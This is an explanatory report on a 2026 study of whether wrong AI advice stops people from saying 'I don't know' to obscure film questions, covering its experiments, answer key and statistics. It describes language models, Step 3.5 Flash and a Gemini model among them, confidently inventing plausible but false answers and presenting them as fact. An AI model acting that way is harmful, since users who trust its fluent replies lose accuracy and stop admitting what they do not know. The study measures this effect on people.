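# The Design of the 2026 Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro Study of AI Advice and Confidence

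## What the study asked and how its five experiments fit together

In July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, researchers at French and Italian universities, published *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five online experiments on whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI system offers them an answer. They asked 3,132 people six difficult questions about films and let them leave any question unanswered. Some participants had access to AI advice, which was nearly always wrong. In all five experiments, these participants declined to answer far less often than those without access.

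Chiara Marcoccia works at the École Normale Supérieure. Walter Quattrociocchi is a full professor at Sapienza University of Rome, where he leads the Center of Data Science and Complexity for Society, and Valerio Capraro is an associate professor of general psychology at the University of Milano-Bicocca. All three designed the experiments, and Marcoccia and Capraro analysed the data and wrote the first draft. They posted the paper on 15 July 2026 as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal has reviewed and accepted it. They also released the data, analysis code and participant instructions, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

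### Whether people answer at all

The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by the Chinese company StepFun. A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text, such as a reply to a question. Such systems are based on what an article in Scientific American describes as "patterns in text rather than contact with the world", so their replies can be fluent but false. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model makes up a false answer and states it as fact. One of the six questions was about the vehicle that a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. In one reply, Step 3.5 Flash gave an Alfa Romeo instead of the correct answer, a Toyota Aygo.

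Marcoccia and colleagues write that a language model must always produce an output and does not itself suspend judgment when it is ignorant. This is too strong as a general rule, since the output can be "I don't know", but it fits the advice in these experiments. The researchers recorded 18 answers from Step 3.5 Flash, three per question, and showed them to participants in four of the five experiments. Each of the 18 gives a particular animal, colour, hairstyle or vehicle as the answer.

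The authors wanted to know whether people still decline to answer when AI advice is available. They call declining "judgment suspension", which includes writing "I don't know", leaving the box blank or typing something meaningless. In The Next Web's news report on the study, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Capraro says this matters because saying "I don't know" represents "the recognition of the limits of our own knowledge".

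Most earlier research on advice measured how far people move towards an adviser's estimate. In the usual set-up, a person makes an estimate, sees the adviser's and then gives a final one. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way, even where moving halfway would make them more accurate. Because everyone gives a final estimate, this set-up shows what people answer but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer.

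Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 1996 model of memory by the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, which describes how people answer questions when they are allowed to decline. A person finds a best candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right (*p*), and gives the answer only if *p* reaches some threshold *c*. AI advice could change either quantity. Someone who trusts the AI will have a higher *p* after reading its reply. Someone else may trust it no more than their own guess, but find that a ready-made sentence makes answering feel easier, which lowers *c*.

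Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro lean towards a change in *c*, suggesting that people demand less certainty of themselves before answering once they have read a fluent reply. They rightly list trust in the AI among the explanations that future work should separate, because the number of unanswered questions would fall in either case. The confidence ratings from one experiment provide evidence about *p* but little about *c*.

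### The authors' reason for using wrong advice

If the AI had been reliable, a drop in "I don't know" answers would have been hard to interpret. In any experiment with a good adviser, the data cannot show whether people decline less often because they are using a good source sensibly, because they habitually accept whatever is on offer, or both. For example, a participant without the AI might write "I don't know" when asked about a film they have never seen, while a participant with it copies the AI's correct answer. Nobody would call that a loss of judgment, because the second participant had better information and used it.

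Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI nearly always gets wrong, with the stated aim of separating the use of AI from its accuracy. Since the AI typically erred, they argue, the fall in judgment suspension "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". A participant who copied the advice gained no knowledge by doing so, and would usually have done better to leave the box empty.

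The argument rests on how good the advice actually was, so it is only as strong as the link between that and how good participants had reason to think it was.

The questions also had to be hard for people. If most participants knew the answers, hardly anyone would decline to answer even without AI, so the advice could not reduce that number much.

### How the experiments compare people

In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI condition, where advice was available, or a baseline condition, where it was not. Because chance alone decides who lands in which group, the two groups should contain roughly equal numbers of film buffs, and of people who hate to admit ignorance. If the groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the likely cause is the availability of advice.

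The study uses a between-subjects design, which compares different people in each condition. With six fixed questions there was little alternative, because anyone who had already answered them would carry those answers (and perhaps the AI's) into a second round. The design therefore cannot show that the AI changed a particular participant's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro infer from the group results that some people gave up answers they knew or could have reached. When participants were not paid for accuracy, the AI group answered more questions than the baseline group but got fewer right. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, some people in the AI group must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

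The authors preregistered four of the five experiments. A preregistration is a dated public record of the hypothesis and planned analysis that researchers make before collecting data. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains that naming the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance keeps researchers from adjusting either one until the results look better. They may still depart from the plan if they document and justify the change, according to VU Amsterdam's *Research Support Handbook*.

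Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro preregistered their analysis of judgment suspension. They describe their analyses of correct answers and confidence as exploratory, so preregistration protects the claim about "I don't know" answers better than the claims about accuracy and confidence. The differences in accuracy and confidence are large enough that this is not a worry.

Three of the experiments also varied money. In half of their groups participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for not answering, a payment rule that goes by the name of stakes. Crossing AI (available or not) with stakes (present or not) gives four groups, and it lets researchers look for an interaction, which is a difference in the effect of one factor depending on another. The authors wrote their preregistered analysis as a regression:

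suspension = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · AI + *b*₂ · stakes + *b*₃ · (AI × stakes)

Here suspension is the share of the six questions that a participant declines. AI equals 1 if advice is available and 0 if not, and stakes equals 1 if the payment rule applies and 0 if not. The payment rule changes suspension by *b*₂ for people without AI and by *b*₂ + *b*₃ for people with it, so *b*₃ is the interaction. In a hypothetical example, if the rule raised suspension by 10 percentage points without AI and by 2 points with it, *b*₃ would be −8 points.

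Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people without AI more willing to decline (a positive *b*₂), and that this effect would be smaller for people with AI (a negative *b*₃). The prediction about *b*₃ was their main hypothesis in all three experiments with stakes, but the data didn't support it in any of them.

### From Study 1a to Study 4

The five experiments, numbered 1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4, use the same six questions. Each one after the first changes something in the one before.

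| Study | People analysed | How advice reached the AI condition | Stakes | Confidence ratings | Preregistered | Reason for the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live from the model | No | No | Yes | Test the basic question |
| 1b | 310 | On request, from stored answers | No | No | No | Repeat 1a without failed or slow replies |
| 2 | 812 | On request, from stored answers | In half the groups | Yes | Yes | See whether money for accuracy changes the effect |
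| 3 | 843 | On request, from stored answers | In half the groups, with a reminder on every question | No | Yes | Make the payment rule harder to overlook |
| 4 | 853 | On screen automatically, from stored answers | In half the groups, with a reminder on every question | No | Yes | Remove the choice of whether to see advice |

Study 1a had the simplest design. Participants in the AI condition could send each question to Step 3.5 Flash, read the reply and then type their own answer. A live model can be slow or fail when many people use it at once, and participants whose requests fail get no advice despite being in the AI condition. Study 1b therefore replaced the live model with answers the authors had recorded during Study 1a. They describe 1b as a direct replication and did not preregister it because they considered it almost identical to 1a.

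Neither of these experiments gave participants a reason to care about being right. People who are paid the same whatever they type may copy the AI's reply just to finish, and a skeptic could attribute the whole effect to that. Study 2 introduced stakes to test how much people's behavior changes when errors have consequences. It was also the first experiment in which the authors scored answers as correct or incorrect, and the only one in which they asked participants how confident they were. The sample size grew from about 300 to more than 800 because there were now four groups and the authors wanted to be able to detect a small interaction.

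In Study 2, participants read the payment rule once, before they began. In Study 3, the authors put a reminder of the rule beside every question, in case people had forgotten or ignored it, and dropped the confidence ratings. Dropping the ratings has a side benefit, because rating their confidence after every answer may make people think harder about whether to answer at all. But because both things changed at once, the design cannot show which change was responsible if baseline participants decline to answer more often in one study than in the other.

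Study 4 displayed a stored AI answer with every question, whether or not the participant wanted one. In the earlier experiments, participants chose whether to consult the AI, so the comparison between conditions measures the effect of having access to advice, averaged over people who asked for it and people who didn't. Comparing only the people who asked with the baseline group would not be a fair test, because people who ask may differ from people who don't in how much they know or how readily they guess. Study 4 therefore measures the effect of having the advice on screen, which is closer to what happens when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results.

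The authors randomly assigned participants within each experiment, so each experiment can support a claim about AI compared with no AI. They excluded people who had taken part in an earlier study, so each experiment drew on new participants, at a different time. A claim that displayed advice has a stronger or weaker effect than requested advice would need a comparison between Study 3 and Study 4, and people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

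## Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong

Each of the six questions is about something a viewer can see in a film. For scoring, Marcoccia and colleagues drew up an answer key with the correct answer to each question and the looser answers they also accepted.

| Film | What the question asks | Correct answer | Also acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix and Obelix* | The animal on the bow of the pirate ship | A sea monster or a griffin | A monster, a dragon or a bird |
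| *The Grand Budapest Hotel* | Agatha's "signature hairstyle" | A crown, milkmaid, German, Heidi or halo braid | A braid going around her head |
| *Bend It Like Beckham* | The colour of the team's uniform | White and red | White alone or red alone |
| *Like a Cat on a Highway* | The vehicle that Monica drives | A blue Toyota Aygo from 2008 | A Toyota or just a car, with or without details such as "old" or "blue" |
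| *Momo* | The colour of the turtle | Green, with a brown shell that glows blue during magic | Green, brown or blue |
| *Joseph: King of Dreams* | Asenath's pet | A grey-brown cat called Akia, possibly Egyptian | A cat, with or without its colour, breed or name |

### Details that few people write about

A model trained mostly on text can answer a question about a film if enough people have written the answer down. Reviews and plot summaries cover the story, cast and setting, but rarely mention small visual details such as the colour of a turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues looked for details so minor that online text would mostly omit them, and expected Step 3.5 Flash to make up an answer instead of declining to give one. Other models also make up answers. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reported a test in which an earlier Google model did so in 91 percent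 of the cases where it lacked the answer.

An invented detail tends to fit the facts about the film that the model gets right. In one reply, Step 3.5 Flash said Agatha wore her hair in finger waves and added that the style was popular in the 1930s, when the film takes place. Someone who has never seen the film can't tell that such a reply is false.

People find the questions hard for a different reason. Those who have seen a film may not have noticed the detail, and those who haven't can only guess. *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and *Bend It Like Beckham* are well known in English-speaking countries, while Enzo d'Alò's animated film *Momo* and *Like a Cat on a Highway* are Italian. According to Lumiere, a database of European cinema admissions, *Like a Cat on a Highway* sold 1,463,117 tickets in Italy, 42,596 in Spain and 8,337 in Greece. Four of the five experiments included only people based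 in the United States, and few participants in those experiments are likely to have seen the car belonging to Monica, one of the film's main characters.

The mixture of films is useful because advice can give an answer to participants who have never heard of a film, or displace a faint memory of the shirts in participants who saw it years ago. Marcoccia and colleagues write that the effect held across the whole range, from widely seen films to obscure ones. However, they print only averages over all six questions, so readers have to calculate the effect for each film from the released data.

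The paper also doesn't report how many questions the authors tried before settling on these six. Dropping the ones that Step 3.5 Flash got right would have been reasonable, since the study needed wrong advice. But if the authors dropped many, the rule about minor details predicts the model's errors less well than the final six questions suggest.

### How three commercial assistants did

News reports gave different reasons why the advice was wrong. The Next Web wrote that the researchers used questions "where AI models typically fail". According to TechRadar's *For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important* (2026), the researchers deliberately used a less accurate model.

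According to the paper's supplement, Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9 July 2026, six days before they posted the paper. They report that all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong and were "frequently correct on the other questions", but they give no score. The table below gives this report's own scoring of the 18 printed replies against the answer key.

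| Question | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate ship | Sea monster or dragon-like creature: yes | Gargoyle-like dragon: yes | No single animal: no | 2 |
| Hairstyle | Milkmaid braids: yes | Crown braid: yes | Milkmaid braids: yes | 3 |
| Uniform | Red with white: yes | Red and white: yes | White and red: yes | 3 |
| Vehicle | Scooter: no | No car of her own: no | 2016 Toyota Auris: disputable | 0 or 1 |
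| Turtle | Green: yes | Green, with a patterned shell: yes | Purple shell, pale skin: no | 2 |
| Pet | Cat: yes | Cat: yes | Cat: yes | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 13 or 14 |

Under a literal reading of the key, 14 of the 18 replies are acceptable. Marcoccia and colleagues counted 13 because they rejected Claude's answer to the vehicle question, a Toyota Auris. The key lists "a Toyota" and even "a car" as acceptable, but they presumably reasoned that naming the wrong model made the answer wrong, even though Monica does drive a Toyota.

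That rule is sensible, but applying it everywhere would change other scores. ChatGPT and Gemini both described the turtle's shell as at least partly green, but in the key it is brown. If one wrong detail makes a reply wrong, those two replies also fail and the count drops to 11. The key has no rule for scoring partly right answers, so it is also unclear how to score a participant who typed the wrong Toyota model.

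Claude's reply about the pirate ship may be the best of the 18, but it scores zero. Claude answered that Albert Uderzo, who drew the Asterix comics, changed the figurehead from album to album, and it offered to look up a particular album. The question doesn't name an album or film, and the answer key lists a sea monster, a griffin, a dragon and a bird, which also suggests that there is no single right answer.

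So The Next Web's description is wrong for AI models in general. On five of the six questions, at least two of the three assistants gave an answer that is acceptable under the key. Only the question about Monica's vehicle fits the description, since all four models got it wrong by the authors' scoring. The misunderstanding is easy to make because most of the replies in the supplement are acceptable but appear under a heading that says several leading models "hallucinate".

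TechRadar is closer to the truth, since the choice of model clearly mattered. The authors write that they used Step 3.5 Flash because they needed unreliable answers, but in describing their methods, they say they chose it because it was easy to build into the survey software.

The replies also give reason to doubt part of the selection rule. Claude mentioned fan guides to Agatha's costume and quoted a writer who described her as "all milkmaid braids". ChatGPT credited a fan wiki and a trivia site for what it wrote about Asenath's cat. Assistants sometimes make up sources, but these answers match the answer key, and people are likely to write about a hairstyle distinctive enough to be called "signature". For these two questions, the more likely explanation is that the answer was online and Step 3.5 Flash had not retained it.

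Even the cars in *Like a Cat on a Highway* are discussed online. IMCDb, a fan database of vehicles in films, has a page for the film, *Come un gatto in tangenziale (Like a Cat on a Highway)*, with comments dating back to September 2018. It also has an entry for a background vehicle, *2016 Fiat Panda 1.2 Lounge*, where a commenter gives the engine size and the month of registration.

### Why access to search matters

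Marcoccia and colleagues don't say whether the three assistants could search the web when they answered. Several replies suggest that they could, since ChatGPT and Claude credited particular websites and all three assistants displayed pictures with some of their answers. Step 3.5 Flash received each question through the survey software, with an instruction to answer briefly. Because both the models and their working conditions differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the model and how much from search.

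Search doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Claude answered Toyota Auris and cited IMCDb, which it said rates the car as one that a main character uses a great deal. It then took that character to be Monica. If the entry reads as Claude reported it, Claude found a real fact and drew the wrong conclusion from it. On the turtle question, Claude said it was going by images but still gave the wrong answer, purple. ChatGPT described the football team's uniform as red with white accents, while the pictures in the same reply showed white uniforms with red details. The key accepts either colour, so this mismatch didn't count against it.

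Whether a question is hard for AI therefore depends on which AI is asked and what it can look up. The question about Agatha's hairstyle was hard for Step 3.5 Flash but easy for the three commercial assistants. The question about Monica's car was hard for all of them, although at least one appears to have consulted a database of film cars.

Participants never saw the model's name, and they couldn't tell from the six questions that an AI was likely to get them wrong. Someone used to ChatGPT or Gemini would have been right to expect acceptable answers to most of them.

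### What a replication would need to recheck

Another team could reuse the six questions, but it couldn't assume that a live model would still get them wrong. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains that published test questions can end up in the text used to train later models. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two published test sets were in GPT-4's training data. The study's paper, which is online, includes the six film questions and their answers. A newer model may have learned them from the paper, and an assistant with web search may find it.

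The team would have to test the exact model version that its participants will use, with the same software, instructions and search setting (on or off). It should do this shortly before collecting data, since companies update their models.

One reply per question is too few to test whether a model gets the question wrong, because it can answer differently each time. If a model gets a question right half the time, three replies in a row will all be wrong one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A few dozen replies per question would give a usable estimate of how often the advice is wrong.

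Replaying the stored answers would avoid most of this work, since they stay the same whatever newer models can do. The team would still have to check how hard the questions are for its own participants. For example, an Italian sample would probably know more about Monica's car than an American one. Participants could also open another browser tab and ask a commercial assistant, which, judging by the evidence from July 2026, would answer most of the questions acceptably.

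### Sensible guesses that count as correct

The answer key is generous enough that someone who has seen none of the films could score three out of six by guessing "a car" for the vehicle, "green" for the turtle and "a cat" for the pet. That would beat the participants who had no AI and no payment for accuracy, who got 27.5% of the questions right, or fewer than two out of six.

The accepted answers are generous in different ways. "A cat" fully answers the question about Asenath's pet, so the authors could hardly have rejected it. It is also easy to guess, because cats are common pets and many people associate them with ancient Egypt, where the story takes place. "Green" leaves out the turtle's shell, but it is a fair reply to a question about colour. "A car" tells the reader almost nothing about what Monica drives. The hairstyle question is the strictest of the six, since even the loosest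 answer on its list requires a braid that goes around the head.

A little algebra shows how guesses enter the score. For any one question,

share correct = *k* + (1 − *k*) · *a* · *g*

Here *k* is the share of people who know the answer, *a* is the share of the others who answer anyway, and *g* is the chance that such a guess is on the list. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of participants know the colour of the turtle, that 70% of the rest answer anyway, and that 60% of those guesses are green, brown or blue. The share correct is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 45%. If the key had required the full description, with the brown shell, almost no guesses would have been marked correct and the share would have been close to 5%. A lenient key can therefore raise baseline accuracy without anyone knowing more.

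They also show why the score can't separate knowing from guessing. A score of 45% could come from a group in which 5% know the answer and many others guess correctly, or from one in which 45% know it and nobody else answers. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some people with AI gave up answers they knew or could have reached, but under this key such an answer can be a guess. A participant who would have guessed "green" but instead copies the AI's "yellow" loses a point without losing any knowledge. An unknown part of the AI group's lower accuracy comes from cases like this.

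The authors still had a good reason to be lenient. Hardly anyone in the United States would type "a blue Toyota Aygo from 2008", and a strict key would have put the baseline group near zero on several questions. Wrong advice can't lower a score already at zero, so the experiments could not have detected the harm they were designed to measure. A lenient key also gives credit to people who remember part of the answer, and few people type full descriptions into a survey box.

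A better solution would have been to keep the lenient key and ask participants after each question whether they had seen the film and whether they were guessing. Other researchers can still rescore the released answers with a stricter key and see how much of the gap in accuracy remains. The main result doesn't depend on how answers are scored, because judgment suspension measures only whether people answered.

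### Six questions about one subject

The five experiments produced almost 19,000 responses (3,132 people times six questions), but they all concern the same six details. Adding participants makes the averages for these questions more precise, but neither that nor repeating the experiment on new people shows what would happen with other questions. The pirate ship question, which may have no single right answer, also has a large influence because it makes up a sixth of every participant's score in all five experiments.

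The six questions are also all about details from films, which a person either remembers or doesn't and can do little to work out by reasoning. Someone who gets wrong advice on a sum can redo it, and someone who gets odd advice about their own job may notice that it doesn't fit with what they know. A participant who has never seen *Momo* can't check what the AI tells them about the turtle in either of these ways. Most people also don't mind being wrong about film trivia.

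Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one type of question, but see no reason for the effect to depend on it. They argue that people stop saying "I don't know" because a fluent answer is available, whatever the topic, so the same should happen in any field where an AI readily gives a confident answer. As support, they point out that the films ranged from famous to obscure.

The reply is plausible, but it assumes that fluency explains the effect, which the authors elsewhere leave open. If people answer because they trust the AI, the subject could matter a lot, since a person may believe an AI about a film and distrust it about a medicine. The subject could also matter if having a ready answer makes it feel less risky to commit to one, because the actual risk varies, and a wrong answer about a turtle harms nobody. The range of films doesn't help decide this, because the films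 differ in how well people know them but not in the kind of question asked or the consequences of a mistake.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro call further tests in fields where errors have real consequences a priority. A modest first step would be to add a second set of questions to the same design, about things participants know from daily life, such as the rules of their job or the streets of their town. The advice would be wrong as often as it is for the original questions.

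## Recruiting participants and giving them the advice

Marcoccia and colleagues recruited all participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. Participants answered the questions in Qualtrics, an online survey program, and received a base pay of £0.30. Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how long the six questions took, so readers can't work out an hourly rate.

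Studies 1b to 4 were open only to people in the United States. The authors mention no such limit for Study 1a.

Although the authors screened out people from earlier experiments, a few people completed the same experiment twice. To find them, the authors looked for repeated IP addresses in Study 1a and repeated Prolific IDs in the later experiments. Prolific IDs are the better check because they identify an account, while an IP address identifies an internet connection, which two people who live together may share. The authors kept each person's first submission, which was the right one to keep because by the second attempt the person had already seen the questions and perhaps the AI's answers.

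| Study | Recruitment target | Complete responses | Duplicates removed | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 300 | 317 | 3 | 314 |
| 1b | 300 | 315 | 5 | 310 |
| 2 | 800 | 831 | 19 | 812 |
| 3 | 800 | 862 | 19 | 843 |
| 4 | 800 | 879 | 26 | 853 |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,204 | 72 | 3,132 |

The numbers exceed the targets because some people finished the survey in Qualtrics without registering their submission on Prolific. The duplicates make up about 2% of responses, too few to matter much. One of the supplement's tables on accuracy in Study 3 has a sample of 863, which suggests that the authors ran that analysis before removing the duplicates, although the count is one higher than it should be. The interaction between AI and stakes differs little between that table (6.6 percentage points) and the table without duplicates (6.3).

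A bigger gap in the record is that the paper counts only people who finished. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if more people drop out of one than the other. For example, someone without AI might find six obscure film questions tedious and quit, and that person might well have answered "I don't know" to most of them.

The supplement's statistics imply that 1,278 people with AI and 1,230 people without it completed Studies 2 to 4. Assigning each person to a condition by coin toss would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. So there is no sign that people without AI dropped out much more often, though different kinds of people could have left each group in similar numbers.

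### How many people the experiments needed

Before recruiting, the authors calculated how many participants they would need. Such a calculation starts from the power of an experiment, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For Study 1a they wanted 99% power to detect an effect of *d* = 0.5, meaning that the averages of the two groups differ by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average). A standard approximation is

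people per group ≈ 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *z*₁ is 1.645, for a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-tailed test, and *z*₂ is 2.326, for 99% power. The formula gives about 126 people per group. The researchers' more exact calculation gave 254 people in total, or 127 per group, and they aimed for 300 to allow for dropouts and exclusions.

That was more than the studies needed. If the two groups were about equal in size, the test statistics imply an effect of roughly *d* = 0.9 in Study 1a and 1.3 in Study 1b.

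Studies 2 to 4 needed more people because their main hypothesis was about an interaction. An interaction is harder to measure because it combines chance variation from all four group averages. The authors wanted 95% power to detect an interaction of *f*² = 0.02, where *f*² is the variation the interaction explains divided by the variation the whole regression leaves unexplained. They calculated that they needed 648 people and aimed for 800.

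By convention, researchers call an *f*² of 0.02 small, but in this study it corresponds to a large difference. With four groups of equal size,

*f*² = *b*₃² / (16 × *σ*²)

where *b*₃ is the interaction and *σ* is the standard deviation of judgment suspension within the groups. In Study 3, *σ* was about 30 percentage points, so an *f*² of 0.02 means an interaction of about 17 points. Yet the payment rule raised suspension by only 9 points among people without AI in that experiment. Even if AI had cancelled this effect completely, the interaction would have been 9 points, and Study 3 would have had only about a 56% chance of detecting it.

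The predicted interaction did not appear in any of the three experiments, but with samples of this size, that is only weak evidence against it. The effect of AI itself is so large that sample size is not a concern for that result.

### The model behind the advice

StepFun released Step 3.5 Flash in February 2026, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a page in the chip maker NVIDIA's online documentation. The model has 196 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, but uses only about 11 billion of them to produce each word or piece of a word, which makes it fast and cheap to run. In its launch post, also titled *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun presents the model as one for coding and for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. StepFun also writes that using the internet is now "more critical than static memory". The film questions tested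 memory, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't mention giving the model any way to search.

Step 3.5 Flash's factual recall was ordinary for a model that anyone can download. In StepFun's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), Ailin Huang, Ang Li, Aobo Kong and colleagues report that the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, got 31.6% right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A DeepSeek base model with more than three times as many parameters got 27.0%, and a still larger one, Kimi-K2, got 35.3%. TechRadar's description of a deliberately "less accurate" model is still fair in comparison with the commercial assistants that the authors tried.

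Step 3.5 Flash also worked only with text. Its successor adds a component for understanding images, according to StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash*. NVIDIA's *stepfun-ai / step-3-7-flash* (2026) dates the successor to 28 May 2026, so Step 3.5 Flash was no longer StepFun's newest model in the series when the paper appeared in July.

The authors chose Step 3.5 Flash for its errors and its convenience, and these reasons are compatible. The convenience is easy to believe. On its page for developers, also titled *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun says developers can start using the model "in minutes" over the internet and mentions a free trial through a service called OpenRouter. The authors don't say which service they used.

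Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro also don't report the model's settings. One of these, the temperature, controls the amount of randomness in the choice of each word. StepFun recommends 0.6 for general chat and 1.0 for reasoning. At either setting, the same question can get different answers, which is how one question about a pirate ship got the answers "boar", "crocodile" and "wolf". Another team could download and run the model even if StepFun stopped offering it, but they would have to guess the temperature.

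Since participants never saw the model's name, opinions about StepFun can't have affected the results. Marcoccia and colleagues also write that they have no reason to expect the choice of model to have influenced behaviour, but this is less certain because models differ in how they write. A model that often expressed doubt might leave more people willing to say "I don't know". In this study, the survey software instructed the model to answer briefly, which left little room to express doubt, and none of the 18 stored answers expresses any.

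### From live replies to automatic display

In Study 1a, where participants queried the live model, about 10% of requests failed, possibly because the system was overloaded.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that the failures were too rare to explain the large effect on judgment suspension. A better argument is that failures should make the effect look smaller, because someone who asks for advice and gets none is in much the same position as someone in the baseline condition, and so is more likely to decline to answer than someone who receives advice.

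A rough calculation is consistent with this. In Study 1b, where requests didn't fail, the AI group declined to answer 2.6% of the questions. If participants in Study 1a had asked for advice every time, behaved like those in Study 1b when they got it, and declined as often as the baseline group (35.7%) when the request failed, they would have declined 0.9 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 35.7%, or about 5.9% of the questions. The actual figure was 6.4%.

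From Study 1b onwards, the survey randomly picked one of the three stored answers to each question. Groups with and without stakes therefore received advice from the same small pool, so a difference in accuracy between them is unlikely to come from one group getting better advice. Three answers to each of six questions make 729 (3⁶) possible sets of advice, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set.

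The authors don't explain how they picked the 18 answers from the model's replies in Study 1a, which probably numbered several hundred. They describe the 18 as incorrect, so they may have passed over correct replies. If so, participants in the later experiments got slightly worse advice than those in the first.

Study 4 displayed the advice automatically, but this did not guarantee that participants read it. It was also a limited change, because participants in Studies 2 and 3 had asked for advice on most questions.

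*How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, describes an experiment that comes closer to directly testing the added effect of displaying advice automatically. Its several groups had different degrees of access to a language model, and one saw the model's first answer by default.

### One reply and no follow-up

Marcoccia and colleagues describe giving participants one reply per question in all five experiments. They mention no way for participants to ask for a source, question the reply or try again, all of which users of an ordinary chatbot can do.

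The three stored answers for the football team's uniform are blue, yellow with black trim, and white with dark blue trim. Each participant saw only one of them. Anyone who had tried again and seen a second would have known that the AI was unreliable on this question.

The paper also doesn't report what the authors told participants about the AI's accuracy. If they warned participants that it makes mistakes, the fall in "I don't know" answers is more striking. If they introduced it as a helpful tool, many participants may have taken that as a recommendation from the researchers, who had built it into the survey. The paper doesn't report participants' experience with AI either, so it is hard to judge what they would have expected without instructions.

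The paper also doesn't state whether the instructions allowed people to look up answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro acknowledge that they didn't record whether participants who overrode the AI had consulted other sources, such as the web or another model. The same uncertainty applies to the baseline condition "without AI". The survey supplied no AI there, but participants were at their own computers or phones and could have opened a search engine or ChatGPT.

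If some baseline participants looked answers up, they presumably declined to answer less often and got more questions right. Declining less often would make the effect of AI on judgment suspension look smaller than it would be with no outside help. Their extra correct answers would make the loss of accuracy look larger, unless participants in the AI condition looked things up just as often.

### What a participant who copied everything would score

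Marcoccia and colleagues call the stored answers incorrect, but their own answer key accepts at least one of them.

| Question | Stored answers | Acceptable under the key |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate ship | Boar; crocodile; wolf | 0 |
| Hairstyle | Finger waves; two braids coiled above the ears; loose waves | 0 |
| Uniform | Blue; yellow with black trim; white with dark blue trim | 0 or 1 |
| Vehicle | Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo Giulia; Fiat 600 Multipla | 0 |
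| Turtle | Grey; yellow with black patterns; green | 1 |
| Pet | Monkey; falcon; dove | 0 |
| Total | 18 answers | 1 or 2 |

The turtle is the clear case, because one stored answer is that it is green, and "green" is on the list of acceptable answers, although the same reply wrongly describes the shell as green too. The uniform is open to interpretation. A participant who read "white with dark blue trim" would get the point for typing only "white", which the key accepts, but might not get it for typing the whole phrase, because the real trim is red.

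Some of the answers contain further mistakes that people who knew the film could have noticed. In one, Monica is played by Monica Bellucci instead of Paola Cortellesi. In another, Agatha has a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but in the film it is on her face and shaped like Mexico. Such details probably made the answers more convincing to people who didn't know the film.

Based on the table, someone who sees advice on every question and always copies it would average 1/3 or 2/3 of a question right out of six, which is 1/18 (5.6%) or 2/18 (11.1%). Each stored answer has a one in three chance of appearing, so this person would get the turtle question right one time in three, the uniform question right either never or one time in three, and the other four questions wrong.

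Participants who copy a wrong reply can still score, depending on how they word their answer. The key also accepts "a car" and "an old car" for Monica's vehicle, so someone who read about "a small, older-model Fiat 500" and typed "an old car" would get a point. If participants who copied the reply always shortened the vehicle to "a car", their average would rise to 22.2% or 27.8%. Few people would do that after reading a specific model name, but a few such answers could raise the average slightly above 11.1%.

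In Studies 2 to 4, participants who had AI advice but no stakes answered 9.2% of the questions correctly. This is between the two estimates for someone who copies the AI, so it isn't evidence that any of them knew better than the AI. It also doesn't prove that they all copied, since someone who ignores the advice and guesses wrong also scores nothing.

The turtle question contains a small accidental experiment, because chance decided whether participants who saw a stored answer got "green" or one of the two wrong colours. If the released data record which reply each person saw, other researchers could compare how often people typed the colour they were shown. Similar rates for green and yellow would suggest that people copied the reply without checking it against their memory or common sense. A much higher rate for green would suggest that some did check, although some of these people would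 have typed green without any advice because it is an obvious guess for a turtle.

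## Recording "I don't know", correct answers and confidence

Participants typed their answers, and two of the authors went through the nearly 19,000 responses by hand to identify judgment suspensions. They first agreed to count a response as judgment suspension if it made no real attempt at an answer. Blanks, "I'm not sure" and random typing such as "asdfgh" all count as suspension, but "green?" doesn't, because it names a colour. For the same reason, "no idea, maybe green" would count as an answer.

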